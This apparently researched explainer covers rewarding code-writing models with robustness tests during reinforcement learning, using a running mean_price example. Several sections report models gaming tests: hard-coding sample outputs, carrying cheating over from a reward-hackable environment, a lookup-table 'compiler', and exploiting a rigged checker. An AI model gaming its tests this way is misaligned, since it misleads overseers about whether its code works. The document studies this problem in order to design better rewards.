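# Robustness tests as a reward for code-writing models

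## Training code models on test results

Language models that write computer programs learn much of that skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. For code, the score, called the reward, usually comes from running the program on a set of test inputs and comparing its outputs with the right answers. Most such tests check whether a function gives the right answer on permitted inputs, those for which the task defines an answer. A robustness test checks what the function does with extreme, malformed or forbidden inputs, or when something it depends on fails. Designers can also include robustness test results in the reward. The appeal of doing so and most of the difficulties follow from how training on ordinary tests works.

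The general method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Verifiable" means that a program checks the output, whereas earlier methods relied on a learned model of human preferences. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The method suits programming well because running a short program takes little compute. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than fifty papers, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend test execution as the main reward for code generation whenever tests are available.

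### One task, four attempts

A training task typically has three parts: a problem statement, a reference solution (a trusted program whose outputs are treated as correct), and a suite of tests. Each test pairs an input with the reference solution's output for that input. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out these three parts explicitly.

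In a very small example task, the model must write a function `mean_price(prices)`, and the whole instruction is "return the mean of a list of prices". The model can see two public tests while it writes the code: `[2, 4]` should give 3, and `[5]` should give 5. The training system also has three hidden tests, which it runs only for scoring: `[1, 2, 3, 4]` should give 2.5, `[10, 10, 10]` should give 10, and `[0.5, 1.5, 4]` should give 2.

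The model now writes several programs for this one task, with some randomness in the sampling so that they differ. Each program is an attempt (researchers often say "rollout"). The system runs every attempt against the five tests. Suppose the model makes four attempts, with these results:

| What the attempt returns | `[2, 4]` | `[5]` | `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | `[10, 10, 10]` | `[0.5, 1.5, 4]` | Passed |
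|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line mean: `sum(prices) / len(prices)` | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 2 | 5 of 5 |
| Rounded-down mean: `sum(prices) // len(prices)` | 3 | 5 | 2 (wrong) | 10 | 2 | 4 of 5 |
| Midpoint: `(min(prices) + max(prices)) / 2` | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 2.25 (wrong) | 4 of 5 |
| Memorised answers: `3 if prices == [2, 4] else 5` | 3 | 5 | 5 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 5 (wrong) | 2 of 5 |

The system converts each row into a reward, adjusts the model slightly so that better attempts become more probable and worse ones less so, and repeats the process on other tasks with the updated model. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a run consisted of 768 updates, each on 64 problems with 16 attempts per problem. That comes to nearly 800,000 programs, which is too many for people to read, so training has to rely on tests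 to judge them.

### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 on an easy task means less than a reward of 1 on a hard one, so the algorithm needs some idea of what to expect. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, drops the second network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

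A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, G is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread. A_i is the advantage of attempt i. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and an advantage further from zero causes a larger change.

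Suppose the reward is 1 for passing all five tests and 0 otherwise. The four attempts then earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the one-line mean has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the other three has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. In the basic version of GRPO, every token (a small chunk of text) in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Training therefore makes the whole rounded-down mean program less likely, not just the one extra slash that makes it wrong.

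Only differences within the group count, so a group produces no advantage when every attempt earns the same reward, whether all failed or all succeeded. Such groups are common. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, found that 60% to 70% of groups provided no training signal when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with all-or-nothing rewards and let it revise its code over several turns.

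Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A passing attempt has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one of eight to pass, but 1 if four pass. Some training recipes leave the division out, including the one in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) and that of Wang and colleagues, whose model scored slightly lower when they put it back.

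### Why some tests stay hidden

The memorised answers in the table pass both public tests. If the reward came from the public tests alone, all four attempts would receive the full reward, and the model would learn nothing about means from the group. If another attempt in the group had crashed, training would reinforce the memorised answers as strongly as the real solution. Hidden tests distinguish the two because a program that fits only the public tests is likely to fail on other inputs.

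In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built this separation into training on competition problems. Their model wrote a program, received its results on the public tests, and could revise it, up to three versions in all. The system ran the private tests only after the final version, and the reward was positive only if that version passed every public and private test. The researchers give two reasons for the split: with fixed tests, a model could copy the expected outputs from the feedback into its next version, and running the full suite after every revision would be slow. After training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model solved 40.1% of test problems within three versions, up from 27.5%.

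Models do write memorised answers in practice. *X-Coder* (2026) inspected 700 programs from its trained model and found 56 with hard-coded sample inputs and outputs, and four more that returned a constant or some other degenerate guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed every hidden test. The other also contained a correct general algorithm, so it did not rely on its hard-coded samples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained models in an arithmetic environment that rewarded cheating. The models then also cheated on ordinary programming problems, where they were shown up to three tests and the others were hidden.

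Larger tasks leave more room for gaming the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 substantial projects, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, each with one visible test suite and one held-out suite. Every model could pass essentially all the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests were lower. Among the worst results (the 90th percentile), the gap between the two scores widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of test inputs. The gap overstates cheating, though, because the held-out tests combine features that the visible tests exercise one at a time. A program written without cheating can also widen the gap if its parts work badly together.

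### When the tests are wrong

Hidden tests can still misjudge programs. The oracle is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour on a test is right; for `mean_price`, it compares the program's output with the reference solution's. A suite can accept a wrong program (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Without the test on `[0.5, 1.5, 4]`, the midpoint program would be a false positive, since it passes the other four. A test that required exactly 0.2 as the mean of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would make the one-line mean a false negative, because binary arithmetic gives a result slightly different from 0.2.

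Tests accept wrong programs and reject correct ones often enough to matter. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that generating extra tests and discarding poorly covered problems cut the estimated false positive rate of its dataset from 62% to 4%. But carelessly added tests can reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution. They also report that about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong. A wrong reference solution can lead to either kind of error.

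False positives are a problem for training because they repeat. The midpoint program would pass the weakened suite every time, so the error would not average out as random noise does. GRPO uses only the reward, and Gupta and Joshi note that it amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much weak tests harm training. It trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model twice on the same 250 beginner-level Python tasks, once with the original tests as the reward (about three per task) and once with a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points by accepting programs that failed the larger set. On inspection, close to half of these false positives had real bugs, and most of the rest were disputes about what the extra tests demanded. Yet the two models finished only 0.20 points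 apart on unseen tasks. The model already produced the faulty programs before training, and their share of its samples did not grow during training.

That is only partly reassuring, because the model was small and the run lasted only 400 updates. Gupta and Joshi describe a different experiment in which researchers rigged a checker for arithmetic problems so that the word "python" triggered a false positive, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The results seem to differ because the trigger word is easier for a model to exploit. It works on every task, whereas the midpoint formula passes only a test suite with one particular gap.

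### All or nothing, or partial credit

So far the reward has been 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The main alternative is a fractional reward, the number of tests passed divided by the total number of tests. It addresses the problem of silent groups, since attempts that all fail will usually pass different numbers of tests.

With fractional rewards, the four attempts at `mean_price` score 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.218, so the advantages are 1.15 for the one-line mean, 0.23 for the rounded-down mean, 0.23 for the midpoint and −1.61 for the memorised answers. The fraction of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. Training now makes the midpoint program more likely, although it computes the wrong thing, and gives it the same advantage as the rounded-down mean, which is one character away from correct.

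Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in 392 problems on which no attempt in the group passed every test. They had a language model sort the failed attempts into fixable ones and dead ends. In 57.4% of the problems, fractional reward reinforced at least one dead end while discouraging a fixable attempt. One dead end was a brute-force program that passed 84% of its tests before it ran out of time. Compared with all-or-nothing reward, fractional reward sped up early learning in the main configuration but did not improve final performance. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, final performance was lower, at 44.2% of test problems solved on a single try against 46.4% for all-or-nothing reward.

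When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for the fraction of tests it passed, it scored 29.4% on a set of competition problems, below the 31.6% it reached with all-or-nothing reward. They blame easy tests. On 53% of the problems in one large dataset, more than 90% of the tests were already easy for the untrained model, so most of the reward came from things it could already do. A corrected version, which gave the many easy tests less weight and kept an all-or-nothing component, reached 40.4%. Partial credit can therefore probably help, but the raw fraction is a bad way to give it. Li and colleagues had also tried giving harder tests more weight and saw no benefit. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the large gain came when the model could revise its code over several turns. With a single turn, the average improvement was 1.26 points.

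None of this affects the one-line mean, `sum(prices) / len(prices)`, which passes both public tests and all three hidden ones and so earns the full reward under either scheme. Once every attempt in the group earns the full reward, every advantage is zero and training on `mean_price` stops changing the model. But all five tests use non-empty lists of positive numbers, so they don't check what the function does when the list is empty or when a price is negative, such as −3.

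## What robustness tests check that public and hidden tests do not

The one-line mean `sum(prices) / len(prices)` divides by zero and stops with an error when the list is empty. It returns 1 for `[-3, 5]`, treating −3 as a normal price. Even a thousand more hidden tests like the existing three would miss both problems, because hiding a test does not change what it checks.

Whether the model can see a test is separate from what the test checks. Hidden tests usually check for right answers, just as public ones do, and robustness tests can be either public or hidden. For example, a designer could tell the model that `mean_price([])` must raise a `ValueError`, Python's usual error for an unacceptable value, or could keep that check hidden and use it only for scoring. Hiding a test guards against memorised answers, but the designer has to change what the tests check to find a new kind of fault.

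Designers rarely write public or hidden tests for inputs that the problem doesn't permit, partly because every test needs an expected output. The reference solution supplies that output for permitted inputs, but it may fail on others. For example, a reference solution that computes a mean by dividing the sum by the length crashes on an empty list, so someone has to decide what a good function would do instead before anyone can write the test.

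### Inputs and conditions

Suppose the instruction for `mean_price` now says that the list must contain at least one price and that no price may be negative. Rules like these, called preconditions, separate permitted inputs from forbidden ones. The table shows how the one-line mean handles several classes of input, and some conditions mostly unrelated to the values in the list.

| Case | Example | What the one-line mean does | Tests that cover it |
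|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | `[2, 4]` | Returns 3 | Public and hidden tests |
| Extreme but permitted input | `[1e308, 1e308]` | Returns infinity, although the mean is 1e308 | Robustness tests, and hidden tests if their author thought of it |
| Wrong type | `["2", "4"]` (text, not numbers) | Stops with a `TypeError` | Robustness tests |
| Rule-breaking input, visible failure | `[]` | Stops with a `ZeroDivisionError` | Robustness tests |
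| Rule-breaking input, no visible failure | `[-3, 5]` | Returns 1 | Robustness tests |
| Failing dependency | The function must download the prices, and the server does not answer | Not applicable, since it downloads nothing | Robustness tests |
| Time or memory limit | Ten million prices, one second | Normally finishes in time | Hidden tests with a limit, common in competition problems |
| Caller's data left unchanged | `[4, 2]` should still be in that order afterwards | Leaves the list alone | Neither, unless the test also inspects the list after the call |

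Both correctness and robustness tests can cover extreme but permitted inputs. For example, 1e308 (a 1 followed by 308 zeros) is close to the largest value a Python float can hold, so adding it to itself overflows to infinity. The mean of two such values is still 1e308, and a hidden test could check for it. The inputs `["2", "4"]` and `[]` have no correct mean, so a test on them has to check for some other behaviour, such as a particular error.

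Code may have to handle a failing dependency even when its input, such as a list of prices, is valid. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, a 2026 paper on adding error handling to existing code, gives a typical case. A method sends a request to a web server and, if the request fails, must raise the library's own error with the server's message and status code. The model put the check in the right place and chose the right error, but it used names that the project did not define, so the code did not compile. An ordinary test, in which the server always answers, would not need to run the error-handling branch.

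To test a branch that handles a failure, the test system has to cause the failure itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists seven types of fault used to test AI agents that call outside services. Timeouts make up 30% of the simulated faults and internal server errors 25%. The rest are refusals due to too many requests, lost connections, and responses that arrive truncated, malformed or empty. The same faults could be used to test a function that downloads prices.

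Changes to the caller's data are easy to miss because the returned value can still be correct. A program might call `prices.sort()` before averaging the prices, since adding small numbers first can reduce rounding error. It would return the correct mean but leave the caller's list reordered. *VerusEval* (2026), a benchmark for formal specifications of Rust code, counts the final state of any mutable argument as part of the output. An ordinary hidden test could do the same, but people don't usually write correctness tests that way.

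### Older tests, and other meanings of "robust"

Software engineers were testing for robustness long before language models wrote code. The engineering body IEEE defined robustness in its 1990 glossary of software terms as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. That same year, Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published the results of feeding random characters to standard Unix command-line tools. They could crash or hang roughly a quarter to a third of the tools on each version of Unix they tried. They needed almost no oracle (a way to tell whether a program behaved correctly), because a crash is a failure whatever the tool is supposed to do.

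The Ballista project, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, chose its inputs more carefully. It called operating-system functions with combinations of ordinary and awkward values, such as pointers to nothing, and graded the failures by severity. A failure could crash the whole machine, or it could be silent, meaning that the function didn't report an error when it should have. A test program can detect a crash without further information, but detecting a silent failure requires knowing that the function should have reported an error. `[]` and `[-3, 5]` in the table differ in the same way.

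Some definitions of robustness cover silent failures less well. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in model-written code, describes robustness problems as failures to handle abnormal, invalid or out-of-range inputs, or disruptions while the program runs. It says the main goal is for the program to tolerate errors and not crash. A version of `mean_price` that returned 0 for an empty list would meet that goal, but a shop that used the result would treat its goods as free. Whether 0 is acceptable depends on what the caller needs, so "does not crash" is too weak a definition for a reward.

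The literature on code models also uses "robustness" in two other senses, which causes confusion. One is about how a model responds to its instructions. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) look for the smallest expected change in a task description that makes a model produce incorrect code. A model that solved "return the mean of a list of prices" but failed on "give the average price" would lack robustness in this sense, even if its programs checked their inputs carefully. In the paper's tests, which used models several years old, robustness was lower on more complex tasks.

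The other use concerns the grader. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) presents RobustTests, a system that uses nearly correct programs to generate tests that wrong programs cannot easily pass. Adding `[0.5, 1.5, 4]` to catch the midpoint program is an improvement of this kind. It makes the suite harder for wrong programs to pass, but the suite still doesn't test empty lists.

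### Why standard test suites leave out rule-breaking inputs

Benchmark designers have mostly excluded rule-breaking inputs on purpose. The best-known example is EvalPlus, which adds tests to existing benchmarks (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*). It raised the average number of tests for HumanEval's 164 problems from 9.6 to 764.1 per problem.

EvalPlus first has ChatGPT write a batch of difficult inputs for each problem. A mutation program then makes many small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. Removing an item from `[5]` gives `[]`, so mutation can easily produce an input that is invalid for the problem. To filter out such inputs, the researchers wrote each problem's preconditions as assertions, lines of code such as `assert n > 0` that fail if the condition is false. They discarded every input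 that made an assertion fail. For `mean_price`, `assert len(prices) > 0` would remove `[]`, and a second assertion would remove `[-3, 5]`.

EvalPlus has good reason to exclude inputs that break a task's rules. It judges a program by comparing its output with the reference solution's, and the reference solution's behaviour on such inputs may be accidental. If a task doesn't specify what to do with an empty list, one correct program might crash on `[]`, another might return 0, and a third might return nothing. Comparing them with the reference solution on that input would reject correct programs.

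The extra tests were still useful after filtering. Across 26 models, they cut measured success rates by as much as 28.9%. One program they caught was supposed to return the sorted common elements of two lists. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which lost the order. EvalPlus is good at finding mistakes like this on permitted inputs, but a program can pass all its tests without validating any input.

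*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) includes a case very close to `mean_price` that shows what happens without a filter. The paper describes a method that generates tests and asks a user whether each one is right, so that it can discard programs that behave wrongly. For one beginner-level problem, the top-ranked test required the function to return 0 for an empty list. Of 80 different programs, 8 passed, 11 returned something else and 61 crashed. The reference solution also divided by zero on an empty list, so the right behaviour was undefined and the method could not discard any of the 80, even though the test had looked ideal for telling them apart.

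Later work has largely kept the filter and looked for cheaper ways to apply it, since writing assertions by hand is slow and error-prone:

- *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) has a model write a validation program for each problem and checks that it accepts the known valid tests. It also discards inputs on which more than 5% of the results are inconsistent.
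- *SolidCoder* (2026) has a model act as a judge, which rejects a proposed test if the input breaks the problem's limits on range, type or format.
- *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) builds new test suites because automatically mutated inputs might violate the problem's constraints, and gives one agent the job of checking that the new inputs comply.
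- *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) treats any input that crashes the program under test as invalid. The paper concedes that this can exclude valid inputs, since a crash may come from a bug in the program.

The last rule is the most troubling for robustness. If the task allowed empty lists, a program that crashed on `[]` would be wrong, but the crash would cause the rule to remove the test that could reveal the error. The other filters at least depend on what the problem allows or on how several solutions behave.

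Filtered tests, which use only permitted inputs, give no extra reward for a correct input check, though they can penalise a faulty one. Suppose one attempt at `mean_price` is the one-line mean, and another is the same program with a first line that raises a clear error if the list is empty. Both pass every test on permitted inputs and receive a reward of 1, so training does not favour the extra line. If the check also wrongly rejected one-item lists, the second attempt would fail the public test on `[5]`, and training would make it less likely.

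### How often models leave out the checks

Code can pass a project's own tests and still lack error checks. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Unseen Horizons*, had four models write functions for five established C projects and reviewed a sample by hand. They found missing error checks in some of the programs that passed the official tests. In Redis, a widely used database, the human version of one function returns immediately if a pointer does not refer to anything. The model's version uses the pointer without checking, so it could crash the software in a case that the official tests do not appear to cover.

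Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, tried to measure the problem on a larger scale. They gave four open models from 2024, with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, the 230 Java tasks in CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real open-source projects. Each model wrote one program per task. Among the programs that compiled, an average of 43.1% were less robust than the human version, 42.9% were equally robust and 14.1% were more robust. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the best of the four models, 33.9% were less robust.

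The researchers then inspected 400 of the less robust programs by hand, including some that had not compiled. Missing checks accounted for about 90% of the deficiencies, and the most common was a missing check for null, Java's value for "no object". About 70% of the problems were on the first line, where a programmer would normally put input checks. In 69% of the places that lacked a necessary check, "if" was among the model's three most likely next tokens, so the models often came close to writing the check.

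The 43.1% figure depends on a questionable measure. The researchers counted the conditions in each program, such as `x > 5`, and compared them with the conditions in the human version:

RRI = (shared conditions + extra conditions) / (conditions in the human version) − 1

A negative relative robustness index (RRI) means "less robust". The shared and extra conditions together make up all the conditions in the model's program, so the index compares two totals, and any extra condition makes up for any missing one.

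Suppose the human version of `mean_price` has one condition, which checks for an empty list. A model's version that lacks this check but ignores prices above 100 also has one condition, so its RRI is 0 and it counts as equally robust. A program that only calls Python's library function `statistics.mean`, which already raises a clear error for an empty list, has no conditions of its own and gets the worst possible score, −1.

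The weakness shows in one version of the researchers' own system, RobGen, which makes the model more likely to write "if" whenever that word is among its top three choices. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, this raised the average number of conditions per program from 1.97 to 5.40, compared with 2.03 in the human versions. The index would count that as a large gain in robustness, yet the share of tasks solved fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. RobGen did add a sensible missing check in some of the paper's examples, but the researchers did not run the programs on bad inputs chosen to test the added conditions. A reward based on the same count would encourage models to write pointless conditions. The hand inspection is better evidence that these small models left out useful checks, although it covered only programs that the index had already marked down.

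*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) is more informative about current models. Haeri and Ghelichi gave models short task descriptions that left out the rules for unusual inputs, then ran the resulting code on a handwritten test suite that no model saw. The suite included invalid inputs, so it combined hidden correctness tests with hidden robustness tests.

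One task was to turn text such as "2-5" into the list of whole numbers from 2 to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a careful function that rejected a reversed range such as "5-1" with a clear message. But given "1-2-3", an empty string or "-3-5", the function stopped with an obscure message from Python's number conversion. Haeri and Ghelichi report omissions of this kind from every model they tried. This one is fairly mild, and much less serious than a missing null check that crashes a database, because all three inputs already raise a `ValueError`. A test that checked only the type of error would accept the function.

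They also compared two ways of writing tests to find and repair such omissions. One test writer received the full rules, and the other received only the short description and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases. Tests based on the rules led to correct code 38 percentage points more often for each of three Claude models. The tests written without the rules also rejected 33% of the already correct programs, while those based on the rules rejected none. Telling a test writer to try invalid inputs is evidently not enough, because the writer still has to guess what the function should do with them.

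The study does not show how often current models omit checks in everyday work, because its task descriptions were deliberately incomplete. On well-specified algorithmic problems, giving the test writer the rules made no difference. To address the objection that they had picked convenient rules, Haeri and Ghelichi added six tasks with rules from published standards, such as the ISBN standard for book numbers. On those tasks, the rule-based tests caught every bug, while the other tests caught 32%.

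### Failures that pass the tests

A missing check often causes a crash, so the caller at least knows that something went wrong. A program can also fail silently by catching the error and carrying on. In an example from *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), a function tries to save data and, if that fails, logs a warning but still returns the status "ok". The function will pass a test in which saving works, and it will also pass a robustness test that checks only for crashes. To detect this, a test has to make saving fail and then check that the function reports the failure.

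Parris built a scanner that looks for such patterns and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 files by humans, matched by language and size. It found 0.435 serious problems per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group. The clearest difference was in error handling, where 263 AI files and 185 human files failed the scanner's check. The scanner analyzes code without running it, and some of the patterns it flags are deliberate and harmless. The results also vary between samples. Python files from the two groups were about equal in a smaller comparison by Parris, but in the larger one the AI Python files had more than twice as many serious problems as the human ones.

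Parris's explanation is that human raters penalize a crash more than a wrong result, so training on their ratings teaches models to hide errors. This is plausible, but comparing AI files with human files cannot test it. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after such training.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) uses "silent failure" in a different sense, for a code change that passes its tests but leaves or creates a security flaw. The researchers ran seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o mini, on 150 security tasks. Of 1,030 usable results, automatic checks flagged 252 that had passed the available tests, and manual review confirmed 170 of those as silent failures. The agent left out a necessary protection in 82 of the 170, added one that was too weak in 36, and introduced a new flaw in 52. Because the researchers chose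 the tasks for their security content and reviewed only the flagged results, the total is not an estimate of how common such flaws are in general.

Robustness tests could catch some of these failures. In one task, the original code built a system command from outside input, which allowed an attacker to insert commands. The agent added a check on the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The available tests used only harmless inputs, so the repair passed. A test with a short malicious input would have exposed the flaw. In ten other cases, the agent had written a password or another secret directly into the code. Testing with unusual inputs is unlikely to find those, because a program can handle every input properly and still reveal the secret to anyone who reads its source.

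## Deciding what a function should do with bad input

A test on `[2, 4]` is easy to write because everyone agrees that the mean is 3. An empty list has no mean, so a tester has nothing to compare the result of `mean_price([])` with. Software engineers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong. The problem also arises with permitted inputs when the right answer is hard to work out, as with finding the shortest route through a large network. With bad input, it usually arises because nobody has decided what the function should do.

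*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines an oracle as a partial function: it accepts or rejects some test runs and gives no verdict on others. A training system that scores every test as a pass or a fail turns each missing verdict into one or the other, and the model learns from that score as though someone had decided whether the run was correct.

### Whose job is the check?

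*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) treats a function call as a contract. The caller must satisfy the precondition, and in return the function must deliver the promised result. Meyer's example is a Paris courier who delivers a parcel within four hours if it weighs no more than 5 kilograms and the sender pays 100 francs. The courier owes nothing to a sender whose parcel is heavier. Similarly, if the precondition of `mean_price` requires at least one price, calling it with `[]` is a bug in the caller, and the function may crash, return 0 or do anything else.

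Under this approach, a condition belongs either in the precondition or in an `if` statement inside the function, never in both. Meyer was arguing against defensive programming, the common advice to put as many checks as possible in every function, even if its callers have already made them. Redundant checks add code, which can have its own bugs and so seems to need still more checks. If three functions pass along the same list and each checks that it isn't empty, two of the checks are useless, but someone still has to read and maintain them.

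Meyer argues that removing the check from a function doesn't force every caller to make it, because a caller must guarantee the condition but doesn't always need to test for it. For example, if a program has just added a price to a list, the list isn't empty. Where callers do need a test, the function should handle a failure for them if they would all respond in the same way. No single response in the function would suit callers that need to do different things. One caller of `mean_price` might display "no prices yet", while another might abandon a report.

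Raising an error avoids much of this dilemma, because the function detects the problem and the caller decides how to respond. Eiffel, the language Meyer designed around contracts, checks preconditions by default as the program runs and raises an exception if one fails, although developers can switch the checks off. Python's `assert` statements work similarly, and developers can also disable them with an option when they run the program.

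The two approaches suit different parts of a program. Eiffel Software, the company behind the language, recommends contracts only between software modules, and ordinary checks for input from people or external devices. Once programmers fix a faulty caller, a check on it never fires, but they can't stop a user from uploading an empty file. In *JCrasher*, which presents a tool that tests Java code with random inputs, Csallner and Smaragdakis also expect checks in public methods, because unknown code may call them. They admit that this is probably overkill where every caller already respects the preconditions.

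`mean_price` needs no checks if it is an internal helper whose only caller has already validated the prices. If it belongs to a public library or receives data from an upload form, it should reject bad lists itself. A typical training task consists of a function name and a sentence or two, without the calling code, so the model can't tell which case applies. A reward for input checks would therefore sometimes encourage unnecessary code.

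Contracts also can't fully protect a function from a failing dependency, because conditions can change after the caller has checked them. In an example from Eiffel Software, a caller confirms that a file is readable, but another program changes the file before the function reads it. The function can retry a few times. If it still fails, it must either set a flag that the caller can inspect or raise an exception. Eiffel Software considers it worst for the function to return as if it had succeeded.

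*Specification of methods* (Norvell, 2009), a set of university lecture slides, compares four versions of a function that looks for an item in an array, all of which satisfy the contract. One version checks whether the array is missing and, if so, returns 0, which is also the answer when the item is in the first position. Norvell calls this poor programming because anyone who checks for a failure should make it known. This is good advice, but a grader that enforced it would require more than the contract does.

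### What each oracle can decide

Tests on bad input can use four kinds of oracle: an explicit rule in the task, the behaviour of a reference solution, a general requirement for almost any function, and a relation between two runs. The table applies one oracle of each kind to four versions of `mean_price`, all given the list `[-3, 5]`. The rule is "raise `ValueError` if any price is negative", and the reference solution is the one-line mean, which returns 1.

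| What the program does | Follows the explicit rule | Matches the reference solution | Finishes and leaves the list unchanged | Behaves the same on `[5, -3]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages every price and returns 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ignores negative prices and returns 5 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Raises `ValueError` if any price is negative | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Raises `ValueError` only if the first price is negative | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

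**An explicit rule** is the only one of the four that separates the careful program in the third row from the two that return a number. It still needs well-chosen inputs, because the faulty check in the last row passes on `[-3, 5]` but would fail on `[5, -3]`. Somebody also has to write the rule, and it covers only the cases its author thought of. Barr and colleagues observe that specifications often don't exist, and that those that do quickly fall out of date.

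A reference solution gives an answer whenever it runs, even if nobody intended that answer. Here, comparing against it penalises the program that follows the rule and rewards the one that never checks its input. EvalPlus avoids this by discarding inputs that break a precondition. Its designers, Liu and colleagues, also report that task descriptions in existing benchmarks often fail to state which inputs are allowed or how a function should handle exceptions, which makes capable models look incapable. They suggest adding preconditions to the prompt as well as using them to filter tests.

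A second, independently written reference solution can help expose undecided cases. If one solution returns 0 for an empty list and the other raises an error, the designer knows to look at the task again. Agreement is weaker evidence that the case is settled, since two programmers can easily forget the same check.

**A general demand** can be applied to a function without knowing what the function is for. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) describes how the Ballista project tested 233 operating-system functions on ten systems against the specification "doesn't crash, doesn't hang". Depending on the system, 42% to 63% of the functions tested had robustness problems. The method could not find silent failures or misleading error codes.

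In Python, a tester can't treat every exception as a failure, because raising one is the normal way to reject an input. JCrasher has the same problem in Java and uses a heuristic based on the exception's type and origin. It counts an out-of-range array index as a bug, but it counts an "illegal argument" exception as one only if the exception comes from another public method that the tested method called. In that case, the tested method should have caught the problem before passing the value on.

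A Python version of this heuristic could treat the `ZeroDivisionError` from the one-line mean as an accident and a `ValueError` raised by `mean_price` itself as a deliberate rejection. But Csallner and Smaragdakis acknowledge that, without stated preconditions, nobody can generally tell whether an exception is a programming error. A safer test would require only that the function finish in time and not corrupt the caller's data. This would still catch a program that sorts the caller's list in place and then raises an appropriate error.

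**A relation between runs** lets a tester check a program without knowing the correct output. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed this for programs whose outputs are hard to verify. One of its examples is a program that solves a system of linear equations. Swapping two of the equations must not change the solution, so the tester can run the program on both versions and compare the results. In research on code models, though, "metamorphic testing" usually means testing whether the model itself responds consistently when someone rewrites its input, for example by renaming the variables in a piece of code. All 45 studies reviewed in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) do this.

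Reordering the prices given to `mean_price` must not change the mean, apart from small rounding differences. The midpoint program, which averages the lowest and highest prices, passes this test but fails another that adds 3 to one price in a three-item list and requires the mean to rise by 1. Changing `[0.5, 1.5, 4]` to `[0.5, 4.5, 4]` raises the true mean from 2 to 3, but the midpoint only from 2.25 to 2.5.

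On bad input, a relation can show that a program is inconsistent, as it does for the faulty check in the table, but not whether a consistent response is the right one. A function that always returned 0 would pass the reordering test on every list. Reordering an empty list doesn't change it, so the test can't show how a function should handle one.

### The TiCoder example

A test can score highly even when nobody has decided the right answer. TiCoder, the system in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, asks the user about the generated test that splits the sampled programs most evenly. It scores each test by counting how many programs pass and how many fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger, so a score of 1 means an even split. It ignores programs that crash.

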